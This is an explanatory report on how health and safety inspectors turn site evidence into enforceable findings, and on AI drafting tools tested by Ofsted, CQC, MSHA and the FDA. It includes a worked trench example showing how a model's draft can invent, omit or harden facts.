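# AI-drafted inspection findings and the judgment of health and safety inspectors

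## How an inspection becomes an enforceable finding

Health and safety inspectors visit workplaces, mines, care homes, food premises and drug plants to check whether the operators meet legal requirements. When an inspector concludes that a site falls short, the regulator records a finding, which is a written statement that a condition on site does not meet a stated requirement. A citation is a finding with legal force, usually with a deadline for correction and sometimes a penalty. Inspectors have traditionally written findings themselves from their notes, photographs, measurements and interviews. Some regulators have begun to test drafting tools, which use a language model to write the first version from the same material.

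An inspector makes decisions all the way from the site visit to the finished document, and many of them are recorded only in the wording of a sentence. Knowing where those decisions occur helps show what a machine-written draft might take over besides typing. US procedures are a convenient guide because the agencies publish detailed instructions to inspectors.

### An unprotected trench

Suppose an inspector for the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sees two workers at the bottom of a six-foot-deep trench beside a road. Nobody has sloped the walls back or braced them, and there is no trench box, the steel shield that workers stand inside. The inspector takes photographs and measurements, speaks to both workers, and is leaving when the foreman drives up.

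The rule at issue, 29 CFR 1926.652(a)(1), requires employers to protect workers in an excavation from cave-ins with an adequate protective system. OSHA's *Compliance Directive for the Excavation Standard, 29 CFR 1926, Subpart P* (2021) sets out two exceptions, one for excavations entirely in stable rock and one for excavations less than five feet deep where a "competent person" has examined the ground and found no sign of a possible cave-in. A competent person is someone who can recognize the hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. An excavation six feet deep could therefore be exempt only if it were entirely in stable rock.

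An inspection leads to an enforceable citation through nine steps: choosing the site, observing, recording evidence, matching the facts to a rule, classifying severity, writing the citation, having a supervisor review it, issuing it and, if the employer objects, going through a contest.

### On site

OSHA's *National Emphasis Program on Trenching and Excavation* (2018) requires inspectors to open an inspection whenever they see a trench, even if no violation is visible, after trying to reach their office for authorization. Inspectors have more say over its scope. The inspection is normally limited to the excavation, but they may widen it if another hazard is in plain view.

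*One Day at a Time* (Richardson and Snow, 2026) describes a pilot in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used AI to pick lower-risk facilities for one-day visits. The FDA had completed about 46 visits by late April 2026, and most led to no action. It had not disclosed the data used to select facilities or the cut-off for "low-risk".

Once on site, the inspector judges what deserves a closer look. Nursing home inspectors, called surveyors, practice this skill separately using *iQIES Nursing Homes* (2025), a training workbook from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS is the federal agency that sets the conditions nursing homes must meet to receive public funding. Trainees read short screening notes on a hall of fictional residents, and each decides alone whom to investigate before the team compares choices. One resident, named Bugs Bunny, is first described as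 sitting in his recliner and "seems independent". On a fuller visit, the surveyor sees him smoking with no staff nearby, struggling to hold the cigarette, with burn marks on his pants. A surveyor who relied only on the first note would have had little reason to watch him smoke.

Evidence at a trench can disappear in seconds because workers often climb out when they learn who has come, so OSHA tells inspectors to arrive with a camera ready. Inspectors are never allowed to enter a trench, whatever its depth, and photographs show depth poorly, so they measure it from outside. They can count the rungs of a ladder, measure the height of a worker they photographed in the trench, or lower a plumb bob on a string from a telescoping rod. They should also take at least two soil samples from different places, and they decide how many more to take.

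When recording a hazard, an inspector has to judge what somebody will need months later. The chapter on case files in OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* provides a worksheet for each alleged violation, where the inspector enters the hazard and its location, the likely injury, the measurements and how they were taken, the names of the workers, how long the hazard has existed, and the evidence of what the employer knew. OSHA encourages inspectors to take notes immediately and quote managers verbatim in interviews, since these records tend to be more credible than later recollections. The original field notes must stay in the file.

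### Matching the facts to a rule

Inspectors have to cite the most specific provision that fits, and in excavation work several provisions cover similar hazards. OSHA tells them to use 1926.652(a)(1) where there is no protective system. If the employer had installed the wrong kind of trench box, the inspector would cite the design rules in paragraph (b) or (c) instead. If the trench had been safe in the morning and a wall began to fail at noon, the likely violation would be the competent person's failure to get the workers out, under 1926.651(k)(2). A photograph of the same trench could therefore support different citations, depending on what the inspector learned about the hours before it was taken.

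Picking the provision is only part of the case. OSHA has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not, and the burden lies with the agency, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The OSH Act*. Halprin, in *Review Commission Overcomes Outdated Elements-of-Violation Mantra to Find No Employer Knowledge*, gives the usual list of what it must show:

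- the standard applies;
- the employer did not meet its terms;
- workers had exposure to the hazard;
- the employer knew of the condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence.

Applicability and breach are simple to establish for the trench. It is over five feet deep, it is dug in soil, and nothing supports its walls. The inspector does not need to find cracks or loose earth, because OSHA treats a cave-in as possible in virtually every excavation.

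The evidence of exposure is also strong, because the inspector saw two people at the bottom. If they had climbed out before the inspector arrived, the case would depend on footprints, tools, a ladder and what the workers were willing to say. OSHA accepts such evidence, and it also accepts potential exposure, where the work would predictably take people into the danger. But OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, in its chapter on violations, tells inspectors not to cite for potential exposure if the employer effectively enforces a safety policy that workers know and that would have kept them out of danger.

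This case could fail on employer knowledge. What a supervisor knew, or should have known, usually counts as the employer's knowledge, so the case depends largely on what the foreman knew or should have known. His arrival as the inspector leaves proves only that he knew from that moment. Even an earlier visit would not be enough by itself, because OSHA warns that an employer's mere presence is not enough evidence and that the inspector must record why the employer could have recognized the condition.

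What the inspector saw could have come about in several ways. If the foreman watched the excavator that morning and sent the two workers down, he knew about the hazard, and the law treats his knowledge as the employer's. If he spent the day at another job, the inspector needs facts about what he could have found out, such as how long the trench had been open, whether he could have seen it from the road, how often he visits, and whether a competent person carried out the daily inspection that the excavation rules require. If the foreman had told the crew to stay out until a trench box came, the employer may plead employee misconduct. In most jurisdictions, the employer must then show that it had an adequate work rule, communicated it to workers, had a way to discover breaches, and enforced the rule.

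The note "foreman arrived as I was leaving" does not settle the question of employer knowledge. Employers do win on this point. Halprin discusses a case in which the Review Commission, the tribunal that hears contested OSHA citations, found no employer knowledge of a condition caused by an employee's unforeseen action.

### Grading severity

A severity classification is the grade that a regulator gives a violation, and it drives penalties and follow-up. For the grade of "serious", OSHA has inspectors work through four steps:

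1. Identify the hazard that the rule aims to prevent. At the trench this is a cave-in.
2. Identify the worst injury that one could reasonably expect from it. Here a worker could be crushed or suffocate.
3. Decide whether that injury amounts to death or serious physical harm. It plainly does.
4. Decide whether the employer knew, or could have known, of the condition.

The likelihood of an accident affects the gravity of the violation, and therefore the penalty, but not this classification. An excavator shaking the ground at the edge of the trench, or a crew that had worked in it all week, could raise the penalty without changing the "serious" classification. The employer's knowledge is still unresolved, and the foreman's movements that morning help decide both whether there is a violation and whether it is serious.

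Nursing home surveyors grade each deficiency on a grid with four levels of severity and three of scope. A deficiency is a failure to meet a requirement for taking part in Medicare or Medicaid.

| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate jeopardy to resident health or safety | J | K | L |
| Actual harm, short of immediate jeopardy | G | H | I |
| No actual harm, but potential for more than minimal harm, short of immediate jeopardy | D | E | F |
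| No actual harm, and potential for minimal harm only | A | B | C |

The definition of a deficiency in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026) does not require anything equivalent to employer knowledge, so a nursing home can have a deficiency even if no manager knew of the problem. The likelihood of harm, however, directly affects the grade. Immediate jeopardy means that a home's noncompliance has killed or seriously harmed a resident, or is likely to do so.

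The resident with the burned pants shows how much can depend on that. The workbook mentions no injury to his skin. A surveyor who sees only a potential for harm would start at D, while one who thinks a serious burn is likely would start at J. Those grades are two severity levels apart, and the difference depends on a single estimate. Scope is also unsettled, because the home has reported that he is the only resident who smokes, while he tells the surveyor that he sometimes smokes with others. Somebody has to find out which account is right before choosing a column. OSHA's classification has no equivalent columns. When inspectors group several violations in one citation item, the most serious violation normally determines the grade.

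### Writing, review, issue and contest

By law, an OSHA citation must describe the violation with particularity, name the provision violated and set a reasonable time for correction. When writing up a violation, the inspector has to judge what to assert as fact and on what evidence. OSHA cautions against conclusory phrases such as "reasonable diligence". An inspector who writes that a trench had been open for two days, ten yards from the site office, gives a reason to think the employer could have known about it. Writing only that the employer could have known "with reasonable diligence" restates the legal test.

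The area director, who runs the local OSHA office, reviews the file and decides whether to issue the citation. The director has usually not seen the trench, so the inspector has to judge what to point out: facts that might support a defense, doubts about which standard applies, and novel points that need the agency's lawyers. A reviewer can check whether the evidence in the file supports a sentence, but will find it harder to notice that an interview never took place.

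OSHA normally has six months from the violation to issue a citation. To set the deadline for fixing the problem, the inspector judges the shortest period in which the employer can reasonably do so, and should record a reason if it exceeds 30 days. The director can still amend or withdraw the citation if the inspector cited the wrong standard, described the violation incorrectly, or didn't know a fact that rules out exposure. That power ends when the employer contests the citation, or when 15 working days pass without a contest and the citation becomes a final order. In a contest, the inspector may have to testify, and the remaining judgment is how much the record supports. Under the manual, the file should contain enough detail to reconstruct the whole inspection.

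FDA separates the inspector's view from the agency's much more sharply. At the end of an inspection, its investigators give management a Form 483, a list of conditions that in their judgment may violate the law. FDA tells them to record only what they saw and to omit observations of doubtful or unknown significance, so whether a condition appears on the form depends on how significant the investigator thinks it is. FDA decides what to do only after considering the form, a longer inspection report, the evidence from the site and any reply from the company, so the form is not a final agency determination. Replying is voluntary, though in draft guidance FDA (2026) recommends doing so within 15 business days.

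After an inspector issues a Form 483, the FDA makes at least one more decision before taking a position, so there is still a chance to catch an error on the form. An OSHA citation already has legal force when it reaches the employer. If it contains an error, the employer must contest the citation in time or persuade the area director to change it.

### Judgment and discretion

Inspectors use both judgment and discretion along this chain, and everyday speech often confuses the two. Judgment is the inspector's own assessment of what the facts are, which rule they fall under and how serious they are, and the evidence can show it to be mistaken. Discretion is the room that law and agency policy leave an inspector to choose among lawful responses, so a choice can be harsh, lenient or unwise and still be lawful.

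The inspector uses judgment to decide how deep the trench is and what the foreman knew. If the trench turns out to be four and a half feet deep, the inspector was wrong. Whether to widen the inspection to an unguarded saw nearby is a matter of discretion, because OSHA says that inspectors "may" do so. The agency's choice of verb usually shows whether a decision calls for judgment or discretion, but not always clearly. In its excavation directive, OSHA tells inspectors to "consider" a citation under 1926.652(a)(1), but elsewhere says that one "should be issued" where there is no protective system. An inspector who has evidence of all four elements seems to have little room to do nothing.

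Some decisions involve both judgment and discretion. OSHA describes the correction deadline as a matter of professional judgment, but setting it takes judgment in the sense used here to estimate how long it takes to get a trench box to the site, and discretion to choose Thursday over Friday when either would be reasonable. A single sentence in a draft, such as "The employer knew the trench was unprotected and must correct it by Thursday," can settle both how to read the evidence and which deadline to set.

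When the foreman arrives, the inspector can walk back and question him or get into the car. OSHA expects evidence of employer knowledge, which is a strong reason to walk back, but the inspector has some freedom over what to ask and for how long. If the inspector drives off, the file has a gap that careful judgment at a desk can't fill, so choices about effort on site limit the judgments anyone can make later.

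### Standard wording and machine drafts

Inspectors used some stock wording before language models existed. OSHA's *Changes to the Regulatory and General Industry Standard Alleged Violation Elements* (1994) describes a manual of stock texts, known as SAVEs, for use with automated citation processing. The agency wanted uniform wording, legally adequate descriptions, fewer typing errors and a shorter wait between inspection and citation. One stock text stated that workroom floors "were not maintained, as far as possible, in a dry condition", followed by blanks that the inspector filled in with details such as the east end of the machine shop, water around an injection machine and a slippery surface.

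Inspectors first had to identify the standard in the regulations, then look for a matching text in the manual and compare the two. OSHA told them not to use the manual as a substitute for the standards. If no text fitted, they wrote their own in the past tense, as positive statements of fact, without the phrase "failed to".

FDA works in a similar way. According to FDA's *Inspectional Observations and Citations*, investigators select entries from a database when they prepare a Form 483. Each entry supplies a standard statement tied to a law or regulation, and the investigator can add site-specific details and rank the observations by risk. FDA calls these entries "citations", although they do not have the legal force of an OSHA citation. The database does not cover every rule, so investigators write the remaining observations themselves.

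A language model instead drafts by prediction. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, then train it further to follow instructions better. To produce a finding, the agency's software gives the model instructions, the inspector's notes or a transcript of a recording, and often the relevant rules and a template. The model then writes the draft piece by piece, basing each piece on everything before it. This usually keeps the draft close to the notes, but the model doesn't check finished sentences against the evidence unless the developers add a separate step for that. To turn fragmentary notes into full sentences, the model has to supply verbs, tenses and connections that the inspector never wrote. Given "2 workers in trench, no box, foreman arr. as I left", it may write that the foreman arrived at the end of the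 inspection, or that the foreman was on site during it. Both sentences read well, but only the first matches the notes. With a SAVE, a missing fact left a visible blank for the inspector to fill, whereas a model can write a complete sentence without that fact.

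## Drafting tools that regulators have built or are testing

Inspectors opened OSHA's manual of stock texts only after they had picked a standard to cite. They can use tools built on language models much earlier, and the timing largely determines which decisions the tools can affect. If software marks hazards on a display while an inspector walks through a mine, it can affect what the inspector looks at. Software used after the inspector has reached a judgment can still change the wording of that judgment.

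Two regulators in England and two in the United States have disclosed AI drafting tools. In England, Ofsted inspects children's homes, schools and colleges, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects hospitals, dentists, doctors' practices and care homes. In the United States, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) inspects mines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s work includes overseeing drug plants and drug advertising.

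| Where the tool enters | Tool | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| After the judgment | Ofsted's writing assistant for children's home reports | In development, November 2025 |
| Gathering evidence | Ofsted's survey summarizer | On-site test planned for summer 2026 |
| Gathering evidence | CQC's voice transcription | Three-month pilot, spring 2026 |
| Observing the site | MSHA's headset | In development, with a six-mine pilot announced |
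| Enforcement letters | FDA's Elsa | In use for some letters about promotional material, May 2026 |

### After the judgment: Ofsted's writing assistant

Ofsted's *AI Writing Assistant (Social Care)*, a public record from November 2025, describes a tool that suggests wording for three sections of a children's home inspection report. Until now inspectors have written the whole first draft themselves. With the tool, the work would go as follows:

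1. The inspector exports the written evidence from OneNote, a note-taking program, and enters a final judgment of the home on a web page. The tool does not produce a draft until the judgment is in.
2. A script replaces common acronyms in the evidence with their full forms.
3. The language model works through three drafting prompts and then a further set that applies Ofsted's house style.
4. The inspector receives a Word document. A notice at the top explains that the text is only a suggestion and sets out the inspector's responsibilities.
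5. The inspector saves this document unedited as version 1, then produces version 2, which contains the inspector's changes and the sections written without AI.
6. Version 2 goes through Ofsted's usual quality assurance.

The model is ChatGPT 4.1 Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, running in Ofsted's own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The developers have lowered its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, so that repeated runs on the same evidence differ less. Ofsted planned to replace the model as better ones became available.

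The tool does not draft the requirements section, where the inspector sets out what the home must do to comply with the regulations. Ofsted's reason is that this section takes judgment and decision-making that "must remain entirely with the inspector". This is a substantial restriction because the section is the part of the report closest to a citation. However, the tool may still draft findings elsewhere in the report. For example, a statement that staff did not follow a child's risk assessment would be a finding if following it is a requirement.

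Ofsted has the inspector enter the judgment first so that the draft cannot shape it. This protects the overall judgment, at least if the inspector does not go back and change it. It gives less protection to the many smaller judgments in a report, such as which incident to mention or whether a lapse was isolated, because the inspector may not have settled those before reading the draft. If the software gives the model the judgment along with the evidence, the draft may emphasize the evidence that supports that judgment, which could make a borderline case look clearer than it was.

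Ofsted states that the tool has no influence on inspection functions and assists only with reporting, but its list of risks includes the possibility that "AI-generated wording could influence regulatory findings". The second statement seems closer to the truth, because the published report is much of what an inspection of a children's home produces.

To test the tool, Ofsted invited 14 responsible bodies and selected local authorities to let it use evidence from past inspections whose reports had been published since April 2024. It planned to evaluate 20 cases, along with synthetic evidence written by specialists. It would compare the drafts with earlier human ones, record how long the tool took and ask inspectors if they were satisfied. Twenty cases may be enough to reveal frequent problems with tone or structure, but an error that affects one report in fifty could easily be missed. This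 matters because Ofsted expects a live version to run several hundred times a week.

In November 2025, only a small number of test users had access to Ofsted's drafting tool. Ofsted planned next to run a private trial on selected live inspections, keeping the drafts out of published reports. In its data protection assessment, completed in August 2025, Ofsted concluded that testing was lawful but that before live use it would need to strengthen safeguards and show that such use was necessary.

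Ofsted hopes to save writing time, but it expects quality assurance to involve more comparison with the evidence than before, so some of that time would go into checking. The saved versions should show what the inspector changed, but they cannot show whether the inspector checked a sentence before leaving it unchanged.

### While gathering evidence: surveys, notes and recordings

Ofsted's second tool is for use before the inspector has reached a judgment. Parents of pupils at state schools, and students at further education colleges, can write comments in a survey when an inspection takes place. Inspectors skim the comments on the first day and often analyse them more closely in the evening. Ofsted's *Survey Summarisation Tool* (July 2026) describes software that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to turn a spreadsheet of these comments into a summary, a list of themes with scores for how common each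 one is, and a list of possible safeguarding concerns (signs that a child or learner may be at risk).

The inspector reviews and edits the output and may save parts of it as inspection evidence. Ofsted says the tool supports decisions without making them, but it also wants the tool to help inspectors decide which lines of enquiry to pursue, which gives it influence over the inspection. If forty parents praise the teaching and two describe the same bullying incident, a summary that puts the teaching first may prompt the inspector to visit classrooms when the more important evidence is in the behavior log.

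Ofsted lists the risk that the tool omits a significant comment and that an inspector then gives the matter less weight, trusting the AI's selection of what is important. Early tests found no output that negatively targeted people with protected characteristics, such as race or disability, but the themes did not always reflect the diversity of the responses. The developers changed the prompts and report an improvement. Ofsted also plans to switch off some functions when too few people respond, because the model might elaborate on limited material.

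The testing has been more extensive than for the writing assistant:

- Ten inspectors first tried the functions on 800 synthetic comments.
- Data scientists and inspectors then used real surveys at their desks after the inspections had ended. Six surveys, with 24 to 143 responses each, served to check accuracy, and inspectors tried the tool on another twelve with up to 316 responses.
- Ofsted's researchers ran a further study on six sets of 100 to 190 responses, which they had assembled from real surveys.
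- For summer 2026, Ofsted planned to test the tool on 20 to 30 surveys during live inspections.

In that last phase, only quality assurance inspectors were to use the tool, after reading the responses themselves. The lead inspector would read every response as usual and would not see its output. This sensibly protects the schools involved and allows the tool to be compared with a careful reader. But it cannot show what happens when a lead inspector reads the summary first, which is how the tool would probably affect inspections if Ofsted adopted it.

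Inspectors have good reasons to want help with survey responses. Chantler-Hicks's *Ofsted tests AI to review parents’ and pupils’ survey responses* quotes a former inspector who said reviewing them took about an hour and a half on the first evening, and another who said there could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Colin Richards, also a former inspector, questioned whether AI would pick up significant comments from a small number of people. Ofsted told Chantler-Hicks that it would not roll the tool out until it was confident that the tool was safe and helped inspections. It has also promised that an inspector will still read every response. If inspectors do so, the tool can save them time on sorting and summarizing, but not on reading.

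In an earlier Ofsted trial, inspectors tried AI tools meant to make note-taking easier. An independent report on school staff wellbeing, commissioned by Ofsted, described the first attempts as "clunky" during visit observations. Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted use of AI in inspections doesn’t make the grade*, reported that Ofsted felt the tools created more work and had no plans to use them when its renewed inspection framework began in November 2025. Ofsted refused to disclose how many inspectors took part or what the tools did, which makes it hard for other regulators to learn from the trial. The problem may have been the particular software, or the difficulty of using any software while watching a lesson.

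CQC is also trying ambient voice technology, AI software that captures and transcribes conversations, for example between an inspector and a nurse. CQC (2025) announced that it had secured more than £480,000 from the government's Regulators' Pioneer Fund for an eight-month project, due to end in May 2026. The project aimed to reduce administrative work, gather better evidence and help CQC reach its target of 9,000 inspections by September 2026.

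CQC arranged for 30 inspectors to pilot Magic Notes, a tool from the company Beam, on a small sample of inspections over three months. It first planned to start the pilot in January but postponed it to the end of February. The inspectors came from the teams for primary and community care, oral health and hospitals, so a good result would not necessarily apply to care homes, where many residents have dementia or difficulty speaking. CQC promised to tell providers in advance and let them opt out.

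The software transcribes the recording, and the inspector decides what the conversation proves, which rule it bears on and how serious the matter is. A transcript can still change the evidence, because handwritten notes contain what the inspector thought important at the time, while a transcript contains nearly everything said aloud and nothing that the inspector only saw or smelled. An inspector who relies on the transcript when writing up may give too much weight to a manager who talked at length. But a transcript may also settle a later dispute about what the manager admitted, if the software transcribed it correctly.

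The March 2026 CQC board meeting included an update on the voice pilots, an internal chatbot and wider access to Microsoft Copilot for selected staff (CQC, 2026). From late May to early June, CQC surveyed providers on how it might use voice technology (*Use of Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) in Health and Social Care*, 2026). It planned to use the answers in its evaluation but does not appear to have published the evaluation by December 2026.

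CQC met its inspection target, completing 9,646 assessments according to its August 2026 update, *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*. Magic Notes can't have contributed much to that total, because 30 inspectors used it on a small sample. In the same update, CQC committed only to "exploring" how AI could reduce delays, improve consistency and support regulatory decisions in a new digital system.

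### At the observation itself: MSHA's headset

MSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* describes headsets for inspectors with cameras and an augmented reality display, which lays text or markings over the wearer's view. Computer vision software, which recognizes objects and conditions in images, would detect non-compliance, worn equipment and safety hazards. The inspector would receive alerts and guidance in real time while the system built a digital record of the inspection. MSHA also expects "standardized evaluations" to make inspections more consistent between sites.

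This would combine several steps that the tools in England keep separate. To flag a conveyor as non-compliant, the software has to identify the conveyor, detect that a guard is missing and link the gap to a requirement. Each alert therefore includes a proposed observation and rule. The inspector can check it on the spot, which is an advantage over checking a draft in an office a week later. Hazards that the software misses are a bigger problem, because they produce no alert and the inspector may walk past them. Some violations are also hard to capture on camera, such as a failure to take a methane reading.

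MSHA also plans to use AI to guide inspectors toward the most likely hazards. *Statement of Wayne D. Palmer* (2026), the agency head's testimony to a House subcommittee on January 22, describes a platform that predicts risks at mines from decades of inspection and investigation data. MSHA would feed these predictions into "smart helmets." The predictions may well help inspectors with limited time find more hazards, but they could also draw attention away from hazards that earlier inspectors seldom recorded, since the data contain only what those inspectors found.

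A headset image could bring a mine inspector closer to a citation than it would bring an OSHA inspector. The Mine Act imposes strict liability, as Palmer noted in the same testimony, so a mine operator can be responsible for a violation without having been at fault. An OSHA citation also depends on employer knowledge, which a photograph could not settle at the roadside trench.

Documents differ on how much of that citation the software would write. Kuppa's *Department of Labor AI Strategies* lists, among ideas under consideration for a proof of concept, headsets that would capture video and audio, process the inspection data and "generate documentation based on citations, orders, and regulations for human review". Mangala Kuppa is the chief AI officer of the Labor Department, which oversees both MSHA and OSHA. The software would write and a person would then review, which is nearly the reverse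 of Ofsted's arrangement, in which the inspector commits to a judgment before the software produces any text.

As of July 2026, the Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* had no entry for MSHA's headset or for any tool that drafts citations. The inventory lists several other projects as "pre-deployment", including one that summarizes case files in investigations of employee benefits, so early development alone doesn't explain the absence. The inventory may have been out of date, or officials may have considered the headset too experimental to list. The omission matters because the inventory records whether the department regards each of its systems as "high impact", a label that brings extra duties such as testing before deployment and human oversight.

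Two other entries come closer to inspection work. The department lists HoloLens, an augmented reality headset from Microsoft, for training inspectors to assess dangerous places from a safe location. It also lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for "generating first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials". That description is broad enough to cover a memo, a press notice or possibly part of an inspection file. An agency's inspectors could therefore use a general chatbot to draft findings even if the agency had not built a drafting tool or set rules for one.

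At a Senate hearing on the 2027 budget, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling described the headset as a helmet that "can actually see violations and transcribe the violations" and predicted that it would make investigators 30% more efficient. He gave no data and did not define efficiency. The exchange appears in *Capito Chairs Labor-H Subcommittee Hearing on Department of Labor Budget*, a release from the office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito.

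If he meant that an inspector could complete 30% more inspections in the same hours, each inspection would have to take about 23% less time. Automatic record-keeping could save that much on its own only if inspectors now spend at least 23% of their time on records and the software removes nearly all of that work. Otherwise, inspectors would also have to walk through the mine faster or check less. A pilot could measure this by timing inspections with and without the headset and having a second inspector look for missed hazards.

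Palmer announced in January that a pilot across six mines would begin "soon", but it is unclear whether it has started. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, reports that he has talked about using surface mines in the metal and nonmetal sector, which covers all mines except coal mines. Good results there would not show that the cameras work in the darkness and dust of an underground coal mine. According to MSHA's budget document, the headset is still in development, and the agency expects its "next-generation inspection system" to enter testing in several districts.

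### In enforcement letters: the FDA's Elsa

The FDA is furthest along in using such tools, though not for findings from site inspections. Its internal AI system, Elsa, helps staff with literature reviews, drafting and summaries. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, which Turow wrote for the law firm Skadden about a 2026 food and drug law conference, describes the latest version, Elsa 4.0. The FDA is connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 sources of agency data, so that staff can query them without uploading documents by hand.

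FDA officials had said publicly that the agency was not using AI for enforcement or external communications. According to Turow, officials at the conference in May 2026 acknowledged using it in connection with untitled letters and warning letters about promotional material. A warning letter notifies a company of violations that the FDA considers significant and may act on if the company does not correct them. An untitled letter covers less serious violations.

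These statements are hard to reconcile, since a warning letter is both an enforcement step and an external communication. The earlier ones may have been accurate when officials made them, or officials may have meant that AI does not send or approve letters, which would not rule out staff using it to prepare them. The words "in connection with" do not specify whether Elsa looks for misleading claims in an advertisement, drafts the letter, or both. If it does both, the reviewer receives both the accusation and its wording from Elsa.

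A reviewer can check a draft letter about promotional material against the advertisement, but someone reviewing a draft Form 483 from a drug plant can't go back to see whether the operator's gloves were torn. Experience with advertising letters would so be a weak guide to how well the same system would handle inspection findings. Steven Musser, an FDA official at the conference, described an inspection driven entirely by AI as still theoretical, although the agency uses AI to look for patterns before and after inspections.

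Tiffany Branch, another FDA official, confirmed that AI, like human reviewers, brings its own forms of bias to enforcement communications, and Turow suggests that keeping a human in the lead would reduce only some of it. Turow advises companies to examine letters for signs of AI analysis that no person has reviewed. This is sensible legal advice, but recipients would still have to guess whether a person had reviewed the analysis. The FDA could save the machine draft separately, as Ofsted does, which would give an investigator or a court firmer evidence.

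### Staff shortages and the demand for drafts

Regulators are looking for ways to save inspectors' time partly because they have fewer inspectors. The number at OSHA fell 13%, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Labor Department inspector general figures in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). There are 11.6 million worksites, according to a passage from the inspector general's report reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA faces significant challenges*. OSHA expected that it and the state agencies that share the work would have about 1,720 inspectors for 144 million workers in 2026, or one for every 84,000.

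OSHA data show a larger loss, of more than 180 federal inspectors, in the year to September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) reports that David Keeling, who heads the agency, wants to begin by filling 180 vacancies. New inspectors need training before they can work alone, so hiring will take time to have an effect.

MSHA is more constrained in one respect, because the law fixes the number of inspections. It must inspect every active underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, which came to 20,054 mandatory inspections in 2025. Its total staff, including non-inspectors, fell from the equivalent of 2,152 full-time employees in 2017 to 1,635 in 2026. For 2027 it has requested 1,590, with enforcement staff falling from 1,213 to 1,167. Sonderling expects 160 new inspectors but also defended the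 budget cuts on grounds of efficiency, citing the helmets. Cutting the budget before the savings appear is risky. If they do not appear, inspectors will face the same number of mines with fewer colleagues, and they will have a strong reason to accept whatever the headset drafts.

In England, a survey by the FDA, a civil service union unrelated to the US agency, found that 98% of Ofsted's in-house inspectors worked beyond their contracted hours. Chantler-Hicks reported that three in five worked more than ten extra hours a week, partly because analyzing survey responses took so long.

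CQC is also testing a shorter report format, which needs no AI and is intended partly to reduce inspectors' writing time, according to Mills & Reeve's *CQC signals a more a collaborative approach to regulation* (2026). CQC's reports average 20 pages, compared with 14 in Wales and 12 in Scotland. Shorter reports reduce both drafting and checking, whereas a drafting tool makes long reports easier to produce but no quicker to check.

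## What a model changes when it turns notes into findings

The time needed to check a draft depends on what the model did to the notes. Corrected spelling would leave little to check, but to turn fragments into a finding, the model has to select facts, put them in order, fill the gaps between them, match them to a rule and choose words of degree, such as "approximately" or "repeatedly". Inspectors who write their own findings make the same choices, but they remember the site while making them.

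### From trench notes to a draft

Suppose the inspector at the roadside trench wrote these notes:

> Trench approx 6 ft, no slope / shoring / box. 2 workers at bottom. Worker A: open since yesterday, I think. Worker B: foreman said keep out till box comes. Foreman arr. as I left.

A drafting tool might turn them into this:

> Two employees were working in an unprotected trench approximately six feet deep that had been open since the previous day. The foreman was present during the inspection.

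The draft reads well and most of it is right. The model selected the depth, the missing protection and the two workers, but left out what Worker B said. It placed the foreman directly after the trench, so a reader is likely to picture him beside it. It filled a gap by changing "arr. as I left" to "was present during the inspection". It also dropped Worker A's "I think", which presented a guess as fact. The word "unprotected" points to 1926.652(a)(1), which is the right rule.

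These small changes alter the evidence of employer knowledge, the one element that was still in doubt. In the draft, the foreman was there while two people worked at the bottom, so the agency appears to have proved knowledge. The draft also presents as fact that the trench had been open for a day, which strengthens the case. It omits Worker B's statement, which could have supported a defense of employee misconduct.

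All three changes in this example help the agency. A model may make such changes because finished findings, which it has probably seen in training, rarely contain unresolved questions. It could just as easily err in the employer's favor, such as by omitting Worker A's estimate.

The sentence about the foreman is also nearly true. He arrived before the inspector left, so an inspector who remembers seeing him may not notice the error.

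### Invention, omission, hardening and the wrong rule

Drafts can go wrong in at least four ways. The table shows a draft sentence for each, with the part of the notes it misuses.

| Fault | The inspector's note | The model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: a fact with no basis in the evidence | Foreman arr. as I left | "The foreman stated that the crew had entered the trench that morning." |
| Omission: a relevant fact left out | Worker B: foreman said keep out till box comes | "Two employees were working in the trench without a protective system." |
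| Hardening: a doubt turned into a fact | Worker A: open since yesterday, I think | "The trench had been open since the previous day." |
| Wrong rule: a real requirement that does not fit the facts | No slope / shoring / box | "The competent person did not remove employees after signs of a possible cave-in, as 1926.651(k)(2) requires." |

The faults can overlap. "The foreman was present during the inspection" is an invention, although it is based on a real note. In the last row, the model applied the wrong rule and had to invent signs of a possible cave-in to make it fit.

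Omission is the hardest fault to see from the draft alone because it leaves no sentence to question. A reviewer who doubts that the foreman made a statement can look for the interview and find none. The reviewer can also compare a sentence worded more strongly than the notes with the original wording, and a cited rule with its text. But the sentence about two employees working without a protective system is accurate, and nothing in it suggests that Worker B mentioned an instruction to stay out.

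To find an omission, the reviewer has to go through the evidence and decide whether each item belongs in the finding. Most items don't, so the absence of one doesn't show that the draft is wrong. If a file contains 200 recorded facts and the draft uses 12, the reviewer can check what the draft says by looking up those 12, but has to consider the other 188 to be sure that nothing important in the file was left out. A reviewer who never visited the site also can't supply facts that the inspector saw but didn't write down.

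*DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from Surge AI, which supplies AI training data, contains an example from another profession. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through and she had to start again. Someone could have checked every statement in the answer and found no errors.

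### Chinese environmental cases

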